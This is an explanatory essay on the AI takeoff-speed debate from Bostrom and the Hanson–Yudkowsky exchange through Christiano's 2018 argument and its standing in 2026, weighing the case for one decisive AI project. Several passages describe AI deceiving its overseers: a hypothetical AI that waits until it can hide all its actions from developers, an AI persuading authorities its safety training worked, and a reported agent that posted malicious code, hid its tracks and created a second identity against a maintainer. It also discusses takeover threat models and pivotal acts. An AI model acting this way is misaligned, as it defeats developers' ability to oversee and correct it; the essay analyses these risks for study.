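# How the 2018–2020 turn toward slow takeoff weakened the case for a decisive AI project

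## The case for one decisive AI project before 2018

An AI takeoff is the period when artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers concerned with AI risk have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long that period would last and whether one developer would go through it alone. In much of their writing until about 2018, they assumed a short takeoff with a single winner, so they advised that a careful group should build advanced AI first, then use it to keep anyone careless from building it. Between 2018 and 2020, three lines of work made that assumption much harder to defend. They came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI; AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI; and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology.

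Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This task gets harder when the system is more capable than the people checking its work.

People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with its continuity. Speed is how quickly the takeoff happens in calendar time. A takeoff is discontinuous if a single advance puts some measure of progress many years ahead of its previous trend. Suppose a kind of engine has improved by 10 per cent a year for decades, and a new design then doubles its power. That is about seven years of progress in one step, even if the next decade goes back to 10 per cent a year. A quantity that doubles every week, by contrast, grows without any jump, yet after six months it is 67 million times larger.

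A smooth curve can also feel like a jump to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the same rate of progress changes everything in society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. In Christiano's later sense, "slow takeoff" means that world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, so a slow takeoff could still be quick.

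### Bostrom on speed and lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the older view most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fourth chapter he asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. Katja Grace (2014) summarised his answer for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Much of what later writers called slow would count as moderate on this scale. The speed determines who can respond, because governments can pass laws and found institutions over decades, but hardly anyone outside the project can do anything over a weekend.

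Bostrom's model of the process is one line long:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. Bostrom also defined the crossover, the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the people around it.

In the model, intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (*O*) divided by recalcitrance (*R*). While outsiders supply a steady effort and *R* stays constant, *I* grows linearly. After crossover, *O* grows with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* is still constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also falls as the system improves, say in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*² and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, or in practice grows until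 it meets some limit that the equation leaves out. But if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. The equation is true by definition, as Grace remarked, so the model's predictions depend on how *O* and *R* behave around human level.

Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow as a human-level machine attracted interest and investment and then started contributing effort of its own. He also thought it quite possible that recalcitrance would fall, because researchers might be missing only one last insight, a machine that could read at human level might quickly absorb the whole internet, and a project could scale its system up by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. He contrasted this with improving organisations, where a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He concluded that a fast or moderate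 takeoff looked likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

Grace laid the argument out in ten steps and wrote that she did not think it held. She thought the most disputable step was the claim that strong progress before crossover would either be explosive in itself or bring crossover close. She gave the example of Google making searches 10 per cent faster when its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours on them. This saves 0.05 per cent of work time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is a very weak feedback loop. To reach crossover, a project would have to supply most of its own inputs, and almost no organisation comes close to doing that.

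A commenter under the notes also doubted that a machine would still have easy gains left to make once it reached human level. By then it would probably have read most of the internet, and developers would already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and helpful. This was a good guess about the order of events, since large language models were trained on much of the web long before anyone thought of them as general.

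In the fifth chapter, Bostrom discussed the power that a leading project could gain. A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted by Mateusz of Convergence Analysis. If the project uses that advantage fully, the result is a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a world government or an AI that leaves people alone except to block catastrophes.

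The size of the usual gap between competitors connects the two chapters. In past races, such as those for nuclear weapons or rockets, the runner-up tended to finish months or years after the leader. If a takeoff lasts days, a rival six months behind will not have started its own before the leader's is over. Suppose both follow the same exponential growth curve, six months apart. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. The larger lead comes only from faster growth and doesn't require a discontinuity. The calculation does assume that the rival can neither copy nor buy the leader's work.

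### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson had disputed that assumption for years. In late 2008 he debated it in a series of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist at the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

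Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them over many rounds, keep the results to itself, and come out only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He acknowledged that bursts of mutual improvement happen, but said that they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

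Hanson then gave a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better tools for building computer tools. He led a skilled team that built such tools, and in 1968 they showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. They were far ahead by any reasonable standard. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving their own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools, he wrote, need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. If useful ability in AI also comes from many small advances at many firms, no single firm can hold enough of them to leave the others behind.

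In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky offered the human species as a counterexample. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet human brains are effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains. He guessed that in the human line one improvement led to the next. Better modelling of others, for instance, supported better modelling of oneself. Engelbart's team could improve their tools but not their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence.

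Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the general theory. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor will get ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when the first to arrive can seize and defend resources, and it narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others, most importantly how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They disagreed about which factors would dominate in the case of AI.

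In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame the question so that evidence might settle it. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

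Yudkowsky described three possible worlds by analogy, where *k* now stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence:

- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Each further gain costs exponentially more effort, and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- With *k* slightly above 1 there is "combustion". AI speeds up the whole economy, perhaps to a doubling time of between a month and a year, but no single system contributes more than a sliver of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
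- With prompt *k* well above 1 there is an "explosion". One system finds improvements that it can reinvest at once, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories, and pulls away.

Even if returns are large, one project may not win, because its gains may spread to others. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge compounds, the leading country doesn't draw steadily further ahead, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8 per cent a year against Australia's 3, largely by importing what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because no genes crossed between them. An AI race would resemble the split between humans and chimpanzees if there were few leading projects, if they published little, and if their designs were so different that an improvement to one was useless to another. Under those conditions, he wrote,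 a seven-day lead could grow large enough for the leader to shut down or restrict any competitor it wished.

Yudkowsky leaned towards this local outcome, mostly because he expected the returns to be very large. In an absurdly extreme case, a simple trick yields superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, and nobody else will find it in that time, however open the field is. To a lesser degree, he was influenced by how varied and incompatible AI designs were in 2013, though he respected Hanson's argument that this might change. It did change, and most leading developers now train similar networks by similar methods, so improvements transfer easily between them. The argument from large returns lasted longest, and it does not depend on designs being varied.

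### The argument as four premises

Nobody at the time wrote the case for a decisive project in quite this form, but the pieces fit together as follows.

1. The first project to reach advanced AI gains a very large lead over every other.
2. That lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Alignment has to work at the first serious attempt, and careless rivals would fail at it.
4. So a careful project should get there first and stop the rest.

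MIRI (2017) came close to saying all of this in the "strategic background" to its fundraiser that December. MIRI's staff reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a long stable period to work out what that future looks like. To get one, somebody would first have to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe at any time. MIRI thought the most likely means was some technology that an early AGI would help to develop. The AGI should be aligned and have only the abilities needed for the job, since every extra ability would also have to be aligned. The project that built it should have a large enough technological lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI called such a project "operationally adequate" if it also had, among other things, strong security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. It thought no existing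 project met all the conditions.

Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* said that the list instead described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. It also explained that trustworthy command meant, for example, that non-technical leaders could not object if the technical leaders needed to delete the code and abort the project. This is a demanding standard, and it shows how heavily the argument depends on the character of whoever builds AGI first.

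Yudkowsky calls an action that would end the danger a *pivotal act*. He first used "pivotal" for any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including the destruction of humanity. Researchers kept needing a word for only the beneficial events, and since late 2021 his Arbital page *Pivotal act* has reserved the term for those. Its examples include using a limited AGI to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, or to copy human researchers into software and run them at great speed. Fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would each have ten thousand years to work on alignment in one calendar year. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because AI development would continue as before.

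Yudkowsky explained the idea with a deck of cards. Aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A useful but limited AI is a low card, which may be welcome but doesn't stop the dealing. A pivotal act changes what is left in the deck or ends the dealing. Much of the later dispute is about whether this picture is right, especially whether low cards leave the rest of the deck unchanged.

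Christiano and AI Impacts challenged premise 1. Christiano argued that weaker AI would change the world before the strongest AI arrived, and AI Impacts studied how often past technologies had made the sudden jumps the premise seemed to require. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the objection that grew out of such work: discontinuous jumps are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The second claim repeats Hanson's point about Engelbart.

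Premise 2 was already being challenged in 2014. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's session on Bostrom's fifth chapter, Christiano made a comment that anticipates much of what he wrote later. Another participant had disputed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world, arguing that the team could steal what it needed or dominate some small but critical part of the economy. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially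 if they took the world by surprise, but without such changes he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

The group also argued over the standard historical example, the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One participant thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it could not easily have done the same. Drexler later objected to premise 2 on different grounds, arguing that a highly capable system is not a "superpower" in Bostrom's sense if its rivals have comparable capability.

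Premise 3 rested partly on the expected speed of takeoff and partly on ignorance. If a takeoff lasts days, nobody can test a somewhat weaker system, see what goes wrong and fix the next one. Yudkowsky illustrated the ignorance by contrast with the Chicago pile. Enrico Fermi could draw out the control rod a few inches at a time because he understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, whereas nobody understood cognitive algorithms that well. MIRI also thought that, with most designs, developers who left alignment until the system existed would be delayed by years. The later advocates of iterative deployment, who wanted developers to release gradually stronger systems and learn from each, were denying premise 3. A slower takeoff would allow many serious attempts before the one that mattered most.

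Premise 4 is a conclusion, and the other three premises aren't enough to support it. Somebody also has to be able to tell which project is the careful one, and that project has to stay careful while it hurries. But everyone who believes premises 1 and 2 has the same incentive to win, careless or not. Mateusz makes a similar point about the recent argument that the United States should race China to a decisive AI. That argument involves three separate claims: such an advantage is possible, it would be good for one's own side to hold it, and one's own side can reach it soon. All three could be true and racing could still be a mistake, because rivals react. Before 2018 people more often hoped that competitors would give way. OpenAI's 2018 charter reflects this hope in its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI and start assisting it. Later writers on multipolar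 failure, meaning catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many AI systems with no single one taking over, also questioned the remedy. If the danger comes from interactions among many systems, it is much less clear whom the careful project is supposed to stop.

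## Christiano's 2018 argument that weaker AI would change the world first

The case for a decisive project began with the premise that whoever reached advanced AI first would gain a very large lead. Christiano (2018) questioned this premise in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay published on his blog on 24 February 2018. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff were picturing a world that, shortly before anyone built advanced AI, was much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then, so anyone who finished an AGI would have rivals with powerful AI of their own.

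*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, reviving some of his arguments and adding new ones. Unlike Christiano, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims and thought they distracted from the best part of the argument.

The name "slow takeoff" was misleading, because Christiano expected an intelligence explosion, with accelerating growth, that would take only a few years. He thought AI's power would become obvious well before any disaster, giving researchers and policy-makers some time to respond, but that the world would be changing so fast that they could easily fail unless they had prepared. He disagreed with the fast-takeoff camp about the years before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He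 expected AI to have very large effects in those years, so a slower takeoff meant larger effects sooner.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and objected to the word "sooner". The comparison works if both sides agree on when superintelligence will arrive. If both expect it in 2040, for example, a slow takeoff brings upheaval in the 2030s, while a fast one brings little before 2040. But people who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects they predict may also come later than those of a fast takeoff.

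### From a slightly worse AI to a changed world

Christiano's argument has two steps. First, before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out. Second, the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the better one. If both steps hold, AGI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

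Christiano gave a financial reason for expecting weaker AI to change the world first. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AGI that merely transformed the world, since that would bring half a year of enormous profits. Somebody could also have spent less, earlier, on a fairly large military advantage and used it to seize the later project's assets. Anyone who expects one project to surprise the world therefore has to explain why nobody took these cheaper opportunities first.

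As Christiano described the fast-takeoff story, annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without a period of growth at around 30 per cent. He expected AI that could produce growth of, say, 50 per cent a year to come before AI that could produce 100 per cent, and guessed that the gap would be years rather than months or decades. His critics mostly doubted that weaker AI would have such large effects, not that it would come first.

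### The doubling test

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Output must double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without this condition on timing, a growing economy would always pass the test, because any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

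At 3 per cent growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, a rate never recorded for the world as a whole. The test concerns how sharply growth accelerates, so a slow takeoff can still be short. If successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and the times kept halving, the takeoff would count as slow, yet only eight years would pass between the start of the four-year doubling and the moment when the formula gives infinite output. In practice some physical limit would intervene, but there would still be an intelligence explosion within those eight years.

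AI Impacts checked how unusual a failure of the test would be in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The group took estimates of world output going back to prehistory and looked for any period in which output doubled in *n* years without having earlier doubled in 4*n* years or less. It found two apparent cases:

- Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
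- Between 10,000 and 4,000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture.

The industrial revolution is not on the list, so it counts as slow. The period after 1300 almost qualified as fast. Output doubled in the next 300 years and had not doubled in the previous 1,200, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, which rules the period out. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, which makes this a different kind of case.

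These estimates modestly support Christiano, since nothing in the last 5,000 years of them fails his test. But the data for the two exceptions are very thin, with gaps of a thousand years or more between estimates, and AI Impacts called the older case less clear. That older exception, the arrival of farming, is also awkward for him because it is one of the few events in history that might compare with the arrival of AGI. AI Impacts' larger study, of sudden jumps in particular technologies, has much more data.

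### What a year's lead would be worth

Christiano argued that in a slow takeoff, getting 12 months ahead of everyone else would be about as hard as developing airplanes 30 years early. The world would be making decades' worth of ordinary progress each year, so a project with a year's lead would have made that much progress on its own.

Some arithmetic shows how fast the world would have to be moving for the two leads to match. This is an illustration and not Christiano's own calculation. If output doubles every *T* years, a lead of *L* years corresponds to a factor of

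2^(*L*/*T*)

Thirty years of 3 per cent growth multiplies output by about 2.4. A one-year lead gives the same factor when output doubles about every 9.4 months. When output doubles every four years, a one-year lead multiplies it by only 1.19, and at 3 per cent growth by 1.03.

The factor measures both what the leader has gained and how much everyone else will accomplish before they catch up. Faster growth makes a lead more valuable but also harder to win. Bostrom had mostly considered the value and assumed a lead of several months. Christiano doubted that one project could still be several months ahead once the whole world was spending heavily on the same technology.

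The formula treats a lead in AI as a lead in output, but a single company starts with a small share of the world's output and would still have a small share after multiplying it by 2.4. The formula also doesn't distinguish weapons from general wealth, though a factor of 2.4 in the right weapon could matter far more. Kokotajlo later used history to argue that even short leads could be decisive.

When a reader suggested that a slow takeoff might be worse, because an aligned AI would have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive. Some plans work only if the takeoff is slow, and others only if it is fast. A plan that relies on one careful project stopping everyone else is mainly of the second kind.

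### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano spent much of the essay on arguments for a fast takeoff. The best known, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson, is that if a small change to the brain made humans so different from chimpanzees, a small improvement to an AI might have similarly large effects.

Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because nothing selected them for it. When a process optimises for one quantity, that quantity tends to change smoothly, while others can change abruptly. AI developers will optimise for usefulness all along, so usefulness should improve more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this argument into two claims: human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability throughout, and people will continually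 optimise for whatever makes their AIs more capable. Even if the claim about evolution is right, developers might not know which abilities to optimise for.

Christiano also argued that the comparison should change a reasonable person's beliefs only by a limited amount. Let *p* be the probability that evolution would produce such a jump even if intelligence were an ordinary technology, because it was selecting for something else. Observing the jump can then multiply the odds that intelligence is special by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one third, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 should end with odds of at most 3 to 4.

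Yudkowsky thought that explanations made to account for an inconvenient piece of evidence usually deserve a low probability. He also drew a different lesson from the evidence, which was that a search for better minds can come across small changes that open up a huge range of new abilities. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found such a change to the chimpanzee design, and brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of designing nuclear power plants. He accepted that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, had found another route to some abilities, but he didn't think this ruled out the abrupt route.

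A reader of the original essay raised the case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's. Christiano replied that evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, which made his explanation of chimpanzees somewhat weaker here. He compared differences in human talent with differences in running speed and between cars, then admitted that the numbers seemed to undermine his point. His explanation is plausible for chimpanzees, but it shows only that the human case is compatible with gradual progress in AI, not how smooth that progress will be.

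### A missing insight

A takeoff could also be fast if AGI depends on one crucial idea. Progress would look ordinary until somebody found it, and then that person's project would leap ahead. Christiano thought such leaps were rare in the history of technology, and especially in AI, where successful applications had depended little on single insights. He asked those who disagreed for their best examples.

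One reader suggested looking at algorithms, where a better method sometimes changes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The improvement can be enormous for large problems. Christiano said he knew of no such case with significant economic impact. One example would change his mind a bit, and he would probably change it a lot if such cases were common.

Yudkowsky's examples in 2021 included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, and two systems from the company DeepMind, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes far better than its predecessors. None came from where most of the money was. The Wrights spent almost nothing compared with everyone else working on transport, and Yudkowsky estimated that the AlphaGo team had about 15 people, using a large company's hardware.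 If AGI is like this, somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, even while the world spends trillions on AI in general.

Christiano replied that AlphaGo showed what happens when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even then the jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress. He thought a similar jump would be very hard in an industry that had already invested trillions. He added that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending on AI went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Their disagreement was partly about investors, whom Christiano expected to find any highly profitable approach. Yudkowsky thought investors had seldom done this with important inventions.

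### AI that improves AI

In the earlier debate, Yudkowsky had relied heavily on recursive self-improvement, the process behind "foom". Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. At some point, AI would make AI research as a whole twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would take about a year in total.

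Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with nuclear reactions, this time with *k* at 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a quantity that starts at 1 falls to about 1/22,000 in the first case and rises to about 22,000 in the second. An AI that was mediocre at improving itself might therefore precede a great one by a month or even an hour. Continuity guarantees that the mediocre AI comes first, but not that anyone has much time to use it.

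Christiano's best answer was that if AI's contribution to research rises steadily, it should overtake that of human researchers when AI is roughly as fast as they are, rather than when AI can double its own ability in ten seconds. By then it would have been faster than people for a long time. This answer is persuasive if developers use each new system in their research as soon as it becomes helpful. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were for some reason unwilling or unable to use AI this way and then suddenly began.

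### From technology to effects

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the second step of the argument. He accepted that most of the technology for AGI would exist before AGI, but saw no reason why 95 per cent of the technology should have even 10 per cent of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but haven't gone a tenth of the way to the Moon, and nobody used 95 per cent of the ideas in Bitcoin to run a currency with a tenth as many transactions a year before it.

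An AI's strategic situation could also change abruptly while its abilities changed smoothly. An AI that wants to act against its developers but can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing will probably wait, because they would catch it. A slightly more skilled AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. The developers would see nothing wrong with either AI until it was too late.

The Bitcoin example is weaker than it looks, because a currency is worth much more when everybody uses it, and the leading one can take most of the market. Christiano's claim was about whole industries, where slightly worse products often sell well. But the example of the AI that waits does not depend on markets.

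Yudkowsky also expected laws and institutions to hold back AI's economic effects. In 2021 he pointed out that researchers could design a vaccine in a day but needed far longer to get permission to sell it. He also argued that AI could not build houses where governments did not allow building. He predicted that world output would stay on trend, perhaps growing by 5 per cent a year, until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the institutions and kill everyone. On this view, world output would never double in four years, and its failure to do so would be no reason for reassurance.

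Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He expected some governments to get in the way but found it improbable that all of them would. He also thought that if an AI could end the world without warning, products worth $100 billion a year ought to appear without warning too. Yudkowsky expected the same institutional barriers to prevent such products.

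Christiano and Yudkowsky tried for some time to agree on a bet and mostly failed. Both expected existing trends to continue in the near term, and Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was about the end of the world, when nobody could collect on a bet. They did find one useful marker, a year of 10 per cent world growth, which Christiano thought would very probably come before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if this happened because AI had spread through the economy, it would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true than his own.

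### The trouble with measuring by output

A person could accept that AI will progress gradually and still doubt that this would show up in world output. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Economic growth and the point of no return may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so either could come first.

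Kokotajlo thought that the point of no return would probably come before AI sped up the whole economy. For that speedup, companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. They also need AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. But a political faction might benefit greatly from a single very capable AI even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An unaligned AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people calling for more precautions were paranoid. In other scenarios, rival governments keep their best AI off the market, or AI-written persuasion damages public debate so badly that nobody can agree on what to do.

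Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was already fairly clear that their institutions would spread. Yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, on this analogy, conquest would come before faster growth.

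The precedent shows that power can shift before output does. It gives less support to the old case for one decisive project, since several European states shared the gains and fought one another throughout. Kokotajlo warned against relying on it heavily and said he took Christiano's objection to it seriously. In a comment under the essay, Matthew Barnett cited evidence from economics that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, and that such technologies can reduce output at first.

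Christiano was not convinced when they discussed the essay. Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then use a system in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. This answers the problem of delays, provided that customers can adopt products as quickly as developers can make them.

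*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a simpler difficulty that would exist even without a delay. If the part of the economy driven by AI grows quickly from a very small base, it has little effect on the whole economy until it is about to dominate it.

If, for example, AI's part of the economy quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent, the first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI accounts for about a third of it. Four years earlier, AI accounted for only 0.2 per cent, and total output has grown by about 67 per cent since. No four-year doubling has come first, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's growth rate never changed. If the rest of the economy still grows by 3 per cent, takeoff counts as fast when AI's part multiplies by more than about 3.2 each year, and as slow when it grows less than that.

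Output is also an awkward measure of very uneven progress. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The same basket of goods now costs 55 per cent of what it did. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about 50 per cent. Output measured by that basket would be almost the same with either technology, even though the difference between them might matter militarily.

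### The prediction in late 2026

World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year for most of this century, and in 2026 growth is still far below the 19 per cent a year that a four-year doubling needs. The year of 10 per cent growth that Christiano thought very likely has not happened. AI, meanwhile, has advanced a great deal. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10 per cent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which they say would already be massive.

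If they are right about growth, a four-year doubling is at least a decade away. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could be much closer. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. By superintelligence, he meant systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

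These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff under the doubling test. Suppose superintelligence arrives during 2027 and the first one-year doubling of output starts at the beginning of 2028. The takeoff would count as slow only if output had doubled between the start of 2024 and the start of 2028. With 3 per cent growth in each of the first three years, the economy would have to grow by 83 per cent in 2027. Almost nobody expects that. Without that growth, very strong AI would have arrived in an economy it had barely changed, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

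He had allowed for something like this in 2021, when he said that if the most extreme developments came as early as 2025, some important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in it. A short timeline leaves little time for AI to spread through the economy, however smoothly the technology improves. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a gradual model by the researcher Tom Davidson with a timeline nearly as short. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

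Christiano's claim that weaker AI would come first and help build stronger AI has held up much better than his claim about its effect on world output. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming and eventually AI research. Developers did use weaker AI to build stronger AI, and by autumn 2026 the evaluation group METR had published findings on how AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic. But the effects on world output have been far smaller than Christiano expected at this stage, as Yudkowsky predicted. This doesn't establish the rest of Yudkowsky's theory, in which one system crosses a threshold and far surpasses everything else, because ordinary delays in adoption would produce the same growth figures.

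Christiano now sees the danger as much more urgent. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he also saw meaningful risks within six to 12 months. In the interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed.

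He based the warning on recent events as well as on theory. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him calling the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming", and roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. One of his examples was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid its tracks and created a second identity to argue that its request was reasonable. He had expected a gradual takeoff to provide early warnings of this kind, and in 2018 he hoped that policy-makers would use them. He now doubts that governance is mature enough for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong.

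Others think this timeline is too short. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are evidence about the automation of AI research, not about what comes afterwards. An AI could surpass every human AI researcher and still lack the data to master other fields, and that data might take a long time to collect. If so, very capable AI could still spread through the economy before superintelligence arrives, and takeoff could still count as slow by the doubling test.

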